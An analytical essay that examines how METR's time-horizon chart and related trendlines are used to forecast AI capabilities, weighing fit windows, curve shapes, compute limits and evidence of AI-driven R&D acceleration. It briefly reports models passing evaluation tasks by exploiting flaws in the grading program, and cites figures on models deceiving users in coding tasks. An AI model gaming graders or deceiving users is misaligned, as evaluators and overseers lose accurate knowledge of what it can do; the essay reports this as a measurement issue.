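Linear axes can mislead too, most often when they don't start at zero. On METR's original tasks, o3 had a raw score of 66% and Claude Opus 4.5 had 75%. On a bar chart that starts at zero, Claude Opus 4.5's bar is 14% taller than o3's. If the axis starts at 60%, it is two and a half times as tall. A truncated axis matters most for bar charts, because people judge bars by their length, which is no longer proportional to the value.

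Experiments show that truncating a chart's axis misleads even people who know about the technique. *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Vargas Restrepo and colleagues, 2021) reports five studies in which people judged the differences between bars. Across the studies, 83.5% of participants saw larger differences when the axis was truncated. The effect persisted after participants learned about truncation, and doctoral students in quantitative fields were susceptible too. A warning next to a truncated AI chart would therefore probably not fully undo the effect.

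OpenAI made a cruder error in its livestream launching GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. It showed a bar chart of scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. GPT-5 scored 52.8% without extended reasoning, but its bar was taller than o3's, which stood for 69.1%. The o3 bar was also the same height as GPT-4o's, which stood for 30.8%. In another chart, about how often models deceived users in coding tasks, GPT-5's bar was labelled 50.0% but was much shorter than o3's, labelled 47.4%. The 50.0% label was wrong, and OpenAI's written announcement gave the rate as 16.5%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the episode a "mega chart screwup".

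Viewers noticed the errors quickly because they could compare the bars with the numbers printed on them, such as 52.8 and 69.1. A reader who misunderstands a log axis has no such cue, because the chart itself is correct. Printing each model's horizon beside its point would let readers of METR's chart check at least the values, even in a screenshot.

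## How much do the trendline and the time window decide the forecast?

Two people who accept every point on METR's chart can forecast dates more than a year apart for the same time horizon if they fit the trendline to different years. METR (2026) fitted an exponential to its January results from three starting dates. The doubling time was 196.5 days for models since 2019, 130.8 days since 2023 and 88.6 days since 2024.

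To turn these into dates, start from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 320 minutes and came out on 24 November 2025. With a doubling time of $D$ days, the wait for a horizon of one working month (167 hours) is

$$D \cdot \log_2\left(\frac{167 \times 60}{320}\right) \approx 4.97\,D$$

A working year of 2,000 hours takes 8.55 doublings from the same starting point.

| Fit window | Doubling time | Growth per year | Working month | Working year |
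|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | July 2028 | mid-2030 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold | September 2027 | December 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17-fold | February 2027 | December 2027 |

The choice of time window moves the forecast date for AI to complete tasks that take a person a working month by almost 18 months, and the date for tasks that take a working year by two and a half years. Each further doubling of task length adds 108 days to the gap between the slowest and fastest trendlines.

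Measurement errors affect the forecast less than the choice of trendline and time window. METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, which means the time horizon would reach one working month between May 2027 and February 2028. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, 170 to 729 minutes, gives a similar range of April 2027 to January 2028 when combined with the central doubling time. The changes of under 10% that ErnestScribbler found in the doubling time would move the date by up to about two months. METR's table has no interval for the window since 2024, which gives the most dramatic forecast.

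The forecast also depends on the starting point. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6, which had a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, the three slopes reach a working month in February 2028, June 2027 and January 2027. Starting from this one new model moves the slowest forecast five months earlier with the same slope.

Changing the tasks can also change the slope. On METR's original suite, the doubling time was 165 days measured from 2023 and 109 days measured from 2024. The larger suite of January 2026 lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, which made the line steeper. For the window since 2023, the steeper slope alone moves the date when the trend reaches tasks of one working month almost six months earlier. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The long-run doubling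 time barely changed, partly because METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and reused their old estimates.

### When is a later window justified?

If models did start improving faster in 2024, a line that goes back to GPT-2 includes a slower period that has ended, so the dates it forecasts will be too late. A plausible cause of such a change is OpenAI's September 2024 release of o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. But a shorter window contains fewer models, so an error in measuring any one of them changes the slope more. An analyst who tries several starting dates and keeps the steepest line will probably pick one that measurement errors have made too steep.

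The newsletter *AGI Progress Journal* used about the shortest window possible. It calculated a doubling time of 49 days from METR's first estimates for GPT-5.2 (394 minutes) and Claude Opus 4.6 (870 minutes), which were released 56 days apart. Its fit to all models since 2024 gave about 100 days. The arithmetic for the 49-day figure is correct, but the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 starts at 300 minutes, which is below the estimate for GPT-5.2. The newsletter nevertheless inferred that Anthropic had made a specific breakthrough. Lee, who looked at the same jump, concluded that the recent acceleration might be real or a statistical artefact.

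Even careful estimates for short periods can change quickly. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 135 days for 2025 so far, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. He concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. Five months later, after METR had added newer models and changed its tasks, its fit for 2024 and 2025 together gave 89 days.

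A fairer way to choose between windows is to fix them in advance and see which predicts later models better. In its original paper, METR estimated a long-run doubling time of 207 days but suggested, based on only a few models, that progress might have sped up in 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025. Doubling every 207 days from there gives 150 minutes by the release of Claude Opus 4.5, and doubling every four months gives 290. METR measured 320 minutes, with a lower bound of 170. The faster rate predicted this better, but the slower one could still have been right because the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also uncertain, with an interval of 32 to 106 minutes.

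In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, reviews a forecast she made while Claude Opus 4.5 held the record. She calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She set her own median at 24 hours in case the trend had sped up, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, only two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5 came out.

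The result doesn't settle which window forecasts better, although it seems to clearly favor the shorter ones. Starting from 320 minutes, the trendline since 2019 predicts about 7 hours for February 2026, and the trendline since 2024 predicts about 9.5 hours. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours, which includes both predictions.

Telling the two lines apart takes longer. The ratio between their predictions doubles every 161 days, while METR says its error bars have historically been a factor of about two in each direction. After a year, the gap should be large enough to see. By late November 2026, the three lines predict horizons of about 19, 37 and 93 hours. All three are above the 16 hours at which METR considers its January suite unreliable, so METR needed longer tasks to test them.

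METR's November 2026 update, which used longer tasks, showed continued exponential growth in some capabilities, according to Newsroom America. METR's doubling time is now about 3.6 months (110 days), which falls between the figures for the windows starting in 2023 and 2024. At that rate, models would reach a time horizon of one working month in May 2027, 18 months after Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trendline now looks too slow and the steepest one too fast, although the new tasks may account for part of the difference, as new tasks did in January.

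### The break in the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI kept the older ECI data and fitted two slopes with a break in April 2024, using data up to December 2025. The best score rose about 90% faster after the break, at about 15 points a year, which implies about 8 points a year before it.

Showing both slopes is more transparent than starting the chart in 2024, because readers can see what changed and when. But a line with a break can always fit at least as well as a straight one, since the two slopes can be equal. A better fit alone is therefore weak evidence that the trend changed. New data are a stronger test, and the faster rate has roughly continued, at 14 points a year in Epoch AI's data to September 2026.

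The ECI combines many benchmarks, so its speedup in 2024 suggests that METR's faster trend is not just a product of METR's tasks. The two measures could still share a bias, because both rely mainly on problems with checkable answers, and developers can train reasoning models most easily on those problems.

A possible second break is harder to interpret. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on the benchmark index Anthropic uses has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded more broadly that the speedup was roughly twofold, but could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes a line that suddenly becomes about twice as steep.

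Whether readers see a steeper line depends partly on which models the chart includes. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out. Adding them raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9.

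A jump in the trendline brings every later forecast date forward by the same amount, whereas a steeper slope brings distant dates forward by more than near ones. The two look much alike for the first few models after a break, so readers most need to be careful about extrapolating then.

METR also warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison, so the size of a speedup depends on which years are used as the baseline. Epoch AI's steady 14 points a year is consistent with METR's finding, because one company's models, some of them unreleased, can start improving faster while the public frontier across all companies advances at the same rate as before.

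### Curves that bend upward

Even with the window settled, a forecast depends on the shape of the curve. In a super-exponential curve like the one in "AI 2027", each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first takes $D$ days and each later one is shorter by a fraction $s$, then $n$ doublings take

$$T_n = D \cdot \frac{1-(1-s)^n}{s}$$

The total never exceeds $D/s$, no matter how large $n$ gets, so unlike a straight line on a log axis, this curve reaches an infinite horizon on a definite date.

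Suppose the first doubling takes 196.5 days. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, five doublings take 805 days. If each is only 5% shorter, they take 889 days, less than three months longer. But the time horizon becomes infinite after about five and a half years at 10%, and after almost eleven at 5%. The long-range forecast therefore depends almost entirely on which curve is right, and measurements as noisy as METR's cannot distinguish the two over five doublings.

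Early evidence went against the super-exponential curve in "AI 2027". In August 2025, tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, up from a previous best of 20. A commenter noted that the scenario's curve reached four hours by the end of 2025 and called the result strong evidence against it. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, one of the year's last record-setters, reached 32 minutes, almost three doublings short of that. A slower super-exponential curve could still be right.

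METR defends its use of an exponential trend by citing a comparison in its original paper, which covered models from early 2019 to March 2025. An exponential fitted those data much better than a linear trend or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Most of the evidence for a faster trend came later, so the comparison is little help in judging whether growth is accelerating now.

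Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, refitted METR's task results with a Bayesian model and four shapes for the growth of horizons: linear on a log axis, quadratic, power-law and saturating. All four fitted the data equally well but gave different forecasts. The 95% range for when horizons reach 125 years was June 2031 to October 2033 with the linear shape, and July 2028 to March 2032 with the quadratic. The choice between these two shapes moves the start of the range by almost three years on the same data.

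Naam compares projections with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. In this comparison, the curve in "AI 2027" gives 80% horizons about three times as long as estimates for the same models based on METR's chart. Both are dozens of times longer than the companies' internal figures, so the choice of curve explains only a small part of the gap.

### Curves that level off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They took 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted a sigmoid:

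$$h = \gamma \cdot \sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2), \quad \sigma(x) = \frac{e^x}{1+e^x}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% horizon, $d$ is the release date and $\gamma$ is the ceiling. The other two parameters set how steep the curve is and when it rises. A sigmoid gains the most minutes per month at its inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, and then starts to level off. In this fit the inflection was on 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint appeared. Kwa and colleagues had also tried a sigmoid and found an inflection far in the future.

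The two teams measured error differently, which probably explains much of the disagreement. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so a twofold error on GPT-2's two-second horizon counts as much as a twofold error on a two-hour one. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes, so GPT-2 hardly counts and the last few models determine most of the curve. Those models' horizons rose by a fairly steady number of minutes per month, which looks like the middle of a sigmoid.

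The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But METR's exponential has one fewer parameter and wasn't fitted to minimise errors in minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they judged the curves on the same data they used to fit them.

The sigmoid also failed quickly as a forecast. On METR's original suite, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July. A sigmoid that passes close to both points and reaches half its ceiling in June must level off at roughly 200 minutes. METR had already published an estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, although the interval for that estimate extended down to 110 minutes. Eleven days after the preprint's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose entire interval is above 200 minutes.

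Ge and colleagues put more weight on a second model, in which capability is the product of two technologies:

$$h = \gamma_1 \cdot b(d) \cdot \left(1 + \gamma_2 \cdot r(d)\right)$$

The functions $b$ and $r$ follow separate sigmoids. $b$ represents the base model, and $r$ represents reasoning and is zero for models that don't use it. Ge and colleagues prove, for a simplified version with evenly spaced inflections, that a product of sigmoids grows exponentially at first, then at a falling rate, and levels off after the last inflection. A series of S-curves can therefore look like a single exponential as long as a new technology starts improving rapidly when the previous one flattens.

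In their fit, the base model's inflection came on 21 November 2024, soon after reasoning models appeared, and the inflection for reasoning was projected for 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens.

They also tried exponentials in place of the two sigmoids. The mean squared error rose from 204 to 2,875, which they took as a sign that sigmoid growth was more plausible. That inference is weak because the exponential version reduces to METR's simple exponential when $\gamma_2$ is close to zero, and the simple exponential had an error of only 340. If they had chosen parameters to minimise this error, the exponential version's error would have been no higher than 340. They instead chose parameters to fit passes and fails on individual tasks, so the 2,875 mostly reflects the mismatch between that criterion and mean squared error.

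METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months is evidence against a plateau in mid-2026. Ge and colleagues could reply that they predicted a plateau only if no new breakthrough arrived. That is fair, but it means no one can get a date from their model without first predicting breakthroughs. They leave that question to experts in the field, and say they wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to provide a rigorous forecast of their own.

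METR gives two reasons for not fitting a sigmoid to its trend. It has seen no sign of growth slowing, and when the data cover only the left side of the curve, small changes in the data produce very different ceilings. The failed 200-minute ceiling illustrates this instability. The lack of a visible slowdown is a weaker reason, as it was when Anthropic used it. Deciding whether the trend is a sigmoid requires evidence from outside the chart, such as whether money and computing power will run short.

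### Converting ability into hours

All of these curves take METR's horizons as given. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen re-estimated the horizons themselves, replacing the straight line in METR's success formula with a flexible curve $f$, shared by all AI systems:

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

The number $\alpha$ measures a system's ability, and $f$ converts the human time $t$ into difficulty for an AI. A fuller version also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. To test both versions, they divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from a fit to the other four. Both versions were more accurate than a simpler straight-line model on all 12 of their measures.

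They do not dispute the exponential growth, and their estimates do not use release dates. The corrections are largest for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new values fall outside METR's 95% intervals. Most systems in that range are from the GPT-4 era. Trendlines fitted to data since 2023 or 2024 begin in that era, so this kind of revision can change them more than a line that starts in 2019.

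When they plotted each system's ability $\alpha$, rescaled to fit METR's axis, the points almost coincided with METR's published horizons ($R^2$ = 0.996) and matched them more closely than the re-estimated horizons did. METR's straight line may therefore describe steady growth in a general ability score, which translates into hours of human work only as long as $f$ is close to straight.

Nobody can check how difficulty rises with task length up to a working month, because that is far longer than any task in the January suite. If difficulty levels off beyond a day, models could go from day-long to month-long tasks much sooner than the trendline predicts. If it rises more steeply, models whose ability grows at the same rate would take longer to reach month-long tasks.

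### Which models, which success rate and which attempts?

METR fits its trendline only to frontier models, 11 of the 14 in its January results, which makes sense for forecasting the best available AI. But a model is more likely to count as frontier if its measured horizon is too high by luck, which biases the line upward. A constant bias would not change the slope, but METR's error ranges have widened as models have improved, so the bias may have grown and made the recent trend look a little too steep.

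The required success rate changes the forecast date more than it changes the trend's slope. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is 27 minutes and would have to double 8.5 times to reach a working month. At 130.8 days per doubling, that would happen in December 2028, 15 months later than the date for a 50% success rate. Moss argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude, and an error of that size would move the date by another 14 months.

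METR's correction of March 2026, which cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%, had a smaller effect. A 20% cut undoes about a third of a doubling, which delays a forecast by one to two months, depending on the window. The correction mainly lowered the latest points, so it also flattened the trendline slightly.

Cheating is a much bigger problem. A model sometimes gets a passing score without doing the task as intended, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the grading program. METR looks for such attempts with software and by hand, and human reviewers decide whether to rescore them. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimated horizon was about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating.

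The highest of these values, 270 hours, is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, 11 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months from June 2026, when METR published the values, it reaches a working month in August 2027 starting from 11 hours and in the autumn of 2026 starting from 71 hours. A horizon of 270 hours is already longer than a working month. METR did not consider any of the three values robust.

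## Why expect a straight line on a log plot to continue?

The date you get from a fit window and a curve is right only if growth continues until then. The best-known argument that it will comes from former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner (2024), in his June essay "Situational Awareness". METR's chart didn't exist yet, so he argued from the inputs to AI and from a general impression of what each generation of models could do.

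### Counting the orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner adds up progress in training compute, algorithmic efficiency and what he calls "unhobbling". More efficient algorithms get the same result from less compute, so he treats efficiency gains as extra compute and combines the first two into "effective compute". Unhobbling means removing whatever stops a model from using abilities it already has, for instance by giving it tools, long-term memory or time to reason before it answers. The abstract of his September talk, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Situational Awareness* (2024), says compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow by about half an order of magnitude a year. Together they multiply effective compute by about ten each year.

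The argument has four premises:

1. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, models went from roughly a preschooler's abilities to a smart high-schooler's.
2. Growth in effective compute, along with some unhobbling, produced that improvement.
3. Effective compute will keep growing at about the same rate until 2027, and unhobbling will turn chatbots into agents.
4. A similar increase in the inputs will produce a similar jump in ability.

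Aschenbrenner concludes that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". He uses "AGI" to mean models that are as smart as PhDs or experts and can work beside people as colleagues. He adds that anyone who keeps being surprised by AI should "just start counting the OOMs" (orders of magnitude).

The straight line is in the third premise, which has held up well. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, or 0.7 OOMs, which is faster than he assumed. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year, or 0.54 OOMs, very close to his figure, but the 95% interval is very wide, at roughly 2-fold to 37-fold.

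The fourth premise is weaker. At one OOM a year, the four years after GPT-4 add four OOMs. In the chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner gives a range of three to six, but he puts the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 at 4.5 to 6. At his central rates, the second jump is a little smaller than the first unless unhobbling makes up the difference. Nobody can say whether it does, because unhobbling has no unit and can't be plotted on the chart's axis. He also acknowledges that developers may run short of training data and need new algorithms to get around the shortage.

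### Doubters, pandemics and Moore's law

To justify believing the third premise in advance, Aschenbrenner points to the record of people who believed it before. He writes that others had derided them as crazy a few years earlier, but they "trusted the trendlines" and so predicted the advances that followed. One of his examples is MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. When it came out in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of the problems, and forecasters expected little progress. About a year later, the best model solved half.

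This is good evidence against the doubters but weaker evidence for extrapolating trendlines, because a line through the scores available in 2021 would not have reached 50% in a year either. An example supports extrapolation only if a line someone drew beforehand came close to the result.

In a September 2025 essay, "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again", the Anthropic researcher Julian Schrittwieser compared people who thought AI had hit a plateau to those who dismissed Covid-19 in early 2020, when cases were few but doubling. Extending METR's chart, he predicted that models would be able to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. The comparison illustrates exponential growth bias well, but it is less helpful as a reason to expect more growth, because METR's chart comes with no theory of why the trend has held or when it would slow. Epidemiologists had such a theory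 for Covid-19. They knew that cases were doubling because each infected person infected several others, and could predict that growth would slow once enough people were immune or stayed at home.

Moore's law offers a better answer to the question of why progress should be smooth. Chipmakers kept the number of components doubling for decades through a long series of inventions, many of which reached limits of their own. Adding up many advances irons out the luck in each. Suppose a year's progress on a log scale is the sum of $n$ independent advances, each with average size $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. The total then varies, relative to its own size, by

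$$\frac{s\sqrt{n}}{n\mu} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \cdot \frac{s}{\mu}$$

A trend that combines 100 advances is ten times steadier than any one of them, so a few failures barely change it. It can continue even if nobody knows which invention comes next.

Averaging over many advances steadies a trend only if the advances are independent. Advances in AI depend on the same money, chips and researchers, so a shortage of any of these would slow them all at once. Even a long-running trend can stop. In 2003, the trend in processor clock speeds would have looked about as trustworthy as Moore's law, since both had held for decades. Clock speeds then levelled off in the mid-2000s because faster chips ran too hot, while Moore's law continued.

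### How earlier extrapolations did

METR published its doubling time of 207 days in March 2025, and OpenAI published its doubling time of 3.4 months in 2018, so both trends can now be checked against later data. The table extends METR's line from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and OpenAI's from AlphaGo Zero.

| Line | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
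| METR's, to November 2025 | 150 minutes | 320 minutes (170 to 729) |
| METR's, to February 2026 | 3.2 hours | 12 hours (5 to 66) |
| METR's, to April 2026 | about 4 hours | at least 16 hours |
| OpenAI's, to July 2025 | 2 × 10^31 operations | 5 × 10^26 operations |

METR's trend line predicted too short a time horizon every time, and the error grew. The first miss, on Claude Opus 4.5, is weak evidence because the prediction was within METR's interval for the model on the original tasks, which METR had used to draw the line. At the 80% success rate, the model fell short of the trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes on those tasks, and the same doubling time predicts 37 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Its measured horizon was 27 minutes, which The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* described as about the same as older models.

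Claude Opus 4.6 was harder to reconcile with the old line. Its 80% horizon was a little over an hour, about twice what the line predicted, and its 50% horizon was nearly four times the predicted length. The prediction holds only if Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon was near the top of its estimated range and Claude Opus 4.6's was near the bottom. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was at least two doublings, or about 14 months, ahead of the line.

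METR tentatively suggested early on that the trend had been faster since 2024. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, gives this faster trend as a doubling every three to five months. The faster trend predicted later progress better than the headline figure did.

OpenAI's line was wrong in the other direction, and by far more. Its prediction for July 2025 is nearly 40,000 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which came out that month. Between AlphaGo Zero and Grok 4, compute doubled about every eight months. Part of the error comes from starting the line at AlphaGo Zero, which used an unusual amount of compute for its time. Still, Carey was right in 2018 that experiments growing so fast would soon cost too much. After the line failed, compute kept growing exponentially, but at a slower rate.

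So a reader who trusted either chart would have correctly expected exponential growth to continue but misjudged its speed. The speed matters a great deal for timelines because it determines whether a threshold is two years away or six.

Schrittwieser's prediction came true early if it refers to a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 passed that level in February 2026. At an 80% success rate, models were still far from handling tasks that long.

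An early 2026 self-assessment of the "AI 2027" scenario found that quantitative measures had moved at very roughly 65% of the pace predicted for 2025, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. By November, Zvi Mowshowitz was arguing in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that progress had moved several months ahead of the scenario. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.) The two verdicts are compatible, because the self-assessment mainly covered benchmarks and similar figures from 2025, while Mowshowitz was comparing how much AI was speeding up AI research in late 2026.

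Any such record may also suffer from selection bias. People remember Moore's law and forget the trends that broke, so a list of famous trends makes extrapolation look safer than it is. Nobody would have called METR's chart important if its first dozen points had been scattered at random. This concern is fair for the points up to March 2025, but it doesn't apply to the later ones, which METR measured after the chart was already famous. Those points show that the horizons kept growing for more than a year, though at a different rate. A fair count also has to include OpenAI's chart, which was just as famous among people who followed AI and whose trend broke.

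### What would end the growth?

Every exponential trend in the physical world ends, as the growth in passenger aircraft speed did. Aschenbrenner accepts this, and thinks the present pace can't last much beyond this decade. Companies can raise spending from millions to hundreds of billions of dollars only once, and some of the gains from designing chips specially for AI can also happen only once. He claims the growth will last long enough. If it doesn't, his own reasoning implies a much longer wait, because each further order of magnitude would then take years.

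The dispute is therefore about when. Where all one knows is a trend's age, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's rule gives a rough answer. If the present is a random moment in the trend's life, then the chance that a trend already $T$ years old will last at least another $t$ years is

$$\frac{T}{T+t}$$

Time horizons had been growing exponentially for nearly eight years by November 2026. The rule gives an 89% chance that this growth continues for one more year and a 72% chance that it continues for three. For the faster rate, which began around the start of 2024, the chances are about 74% and 49%. These numbers aren't very reliable, because the rule assumes that we are observing the trend at a random moment, and people noticed METR's trend only once it had lasted a while. But they illustrate why the steeper line deserves less trust over several years than the longer, shallower one.

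Knowing what drives the trend would be better than knowing its age. A trend without a known mechanism gives no warning before it stops, much as Bertrand Russell's chicken, fed every morning by the farmer, had no warning of the morning when he wrung its neck. Whitfill and colleagues supply a candidate mechanism. Their paper, which has a METR researcher among its three authors, treats the time horizon $Y$ as a function of training compute $C$ multiplied by algorithmic efficiency $A$. Efficiency in turn improves through experiments, which use compute $E$:

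$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\beta$ reflects how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and $\lambda$ how much extra experiments help. When $E$ grows steadily, the growth rate of $A$ settles at $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth rate of $E$. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of total compute, the growth rate of the time horizon is

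$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_{\text{compute}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the percentage gain in the horizon from 1% more training compute with the same algorithms. Because both horizons and compute had grown at constant rates, Whitfill and colleagues infer that $\gamma$ is constant. Halving the growth rate of compute would then halve the growth rate of horizons. For example, if compute growth fell from fivefold to 2.2-fold a year, the horizon's doubling time would rise from seven months to 14.

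Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but share training methods. On log axes, horizons rose with compute in nearly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, and a single slope for both families accounted for 91% of the variation within each group of results. The slope was about 0.45, which means that ten times the compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. The line flattened slightly at the top. Some of the larger models had too little training data for their size, but adjusting for this removed only part of the flattening. The researchers call the evidence limited, and most of the horizons were estimated from benchmark scores.

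Next they used OpenAI's own forecast of its spending on compute, as reported in September 2025. In that forecast, compute grows at about the historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. A 50% horizon of one month then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success the delay is seven years, because the 80% horizon starts lower and more of its growth happens at the slower rate. If the slight flattening in the test is real, the delay for a 50% horizon of one week is seven years instead of two.

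The simplest reply to the argument from limits is that the slowdown may come too late to matter. Whitfill and colleagues started from the trend with a seven-month doubling time. But at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, models would reach a 50% horizon of one working month in May 2027, before the date when OpenAI expected its compute growth to slow. The 80% horizon, starting from Claude Opus 4.6, would reach one working month in spring 2028, just as the slowdown begins. A compute slowdown in 2028 would then mostly affect tasks that take several months or years, and work that needs very high reliability.

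Money could run out sooner. A training budget of $1 billion that tripled every year would exceed the annual output of the world economy in 11 years, so spending growth has to slow at some point. Chips and power plants also take time to build, and Whitfill and colleagues cite an argument that lengthening lead times will slow compute growth. But AI companies' revenue has been growing fast enough to pay for much more compute. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026.

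That speed-up comes partly from Anthropic's growing share of the two companies' combined revenue. According to Todd, OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If OpenAI's grows 3.5-fold, the total grows about 4.2-fold in a year that Anthropic starts with a tenth of it, and 6.8-fold in a year that Anthropic starts with half. The combined line can therefore bend upward even if neither company's growth rate rises. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold once it has little market share left to take. If it can't, the combined growth rate will fall, and one source of money for compute will grow more slowly.

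### A line that bends upward

Since 2024, the bigger risk in extending METR's line has been underestimating progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on why. It found a roughly twofold speed-up over a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025, but the estimate covers only well-specified tasks. METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half people working full time, used internal data and about 15 interviews.

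Two years of progress at the old rate would take about 18 months at the low end of METR's range (1.3 times the old speed) and eight months at the high end (3 times).

The central measurement, a 1.9-fold speed-up, uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an unsigned summary of the assessment, reports that the figure depends on METR's choices, with other reasonable analyses giving anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. An earlier analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, suggested instead that Anthropic might optimise more heavily for the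 benchmarks it uses internally, which would inflate its scores. Many of the benchmarks are also close to saturated, so the index is a weak basis for a precise number.

The same analysis suggested that the Mythos jump might be temporary. If Anthropic had used more compute than usual on a larger model, later models would return to a slower pace. METR saw figures for training compute and is confident that faster compute growth did not cause the acceleration. It guesses, with great uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. On its central estimate, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI assistance, instead of twice the old rate.

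If METR is right, there is a problem with the simple version of Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which horizons can grow faster only if compute does and researchers' labour has no effect. METR's statement covers only training compute, so a surge in experimental compute could still explain the change within the model, but METR attributes most of the change to AI doing research work. Whitfill and colleagues said from the start that their forecasts would fail if AI labour began to drive progress by itself.

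Anthropic's staff think the help is far greater than twofold. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort, Infobae reports. Both figures can still be true, because if 55% of the work goes 12 times as fast and the rest doesn't speed up, the whole goes only twice as fast.

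Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version, and METR states that it redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could say that it had relied on redacted material, but not what the material was. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

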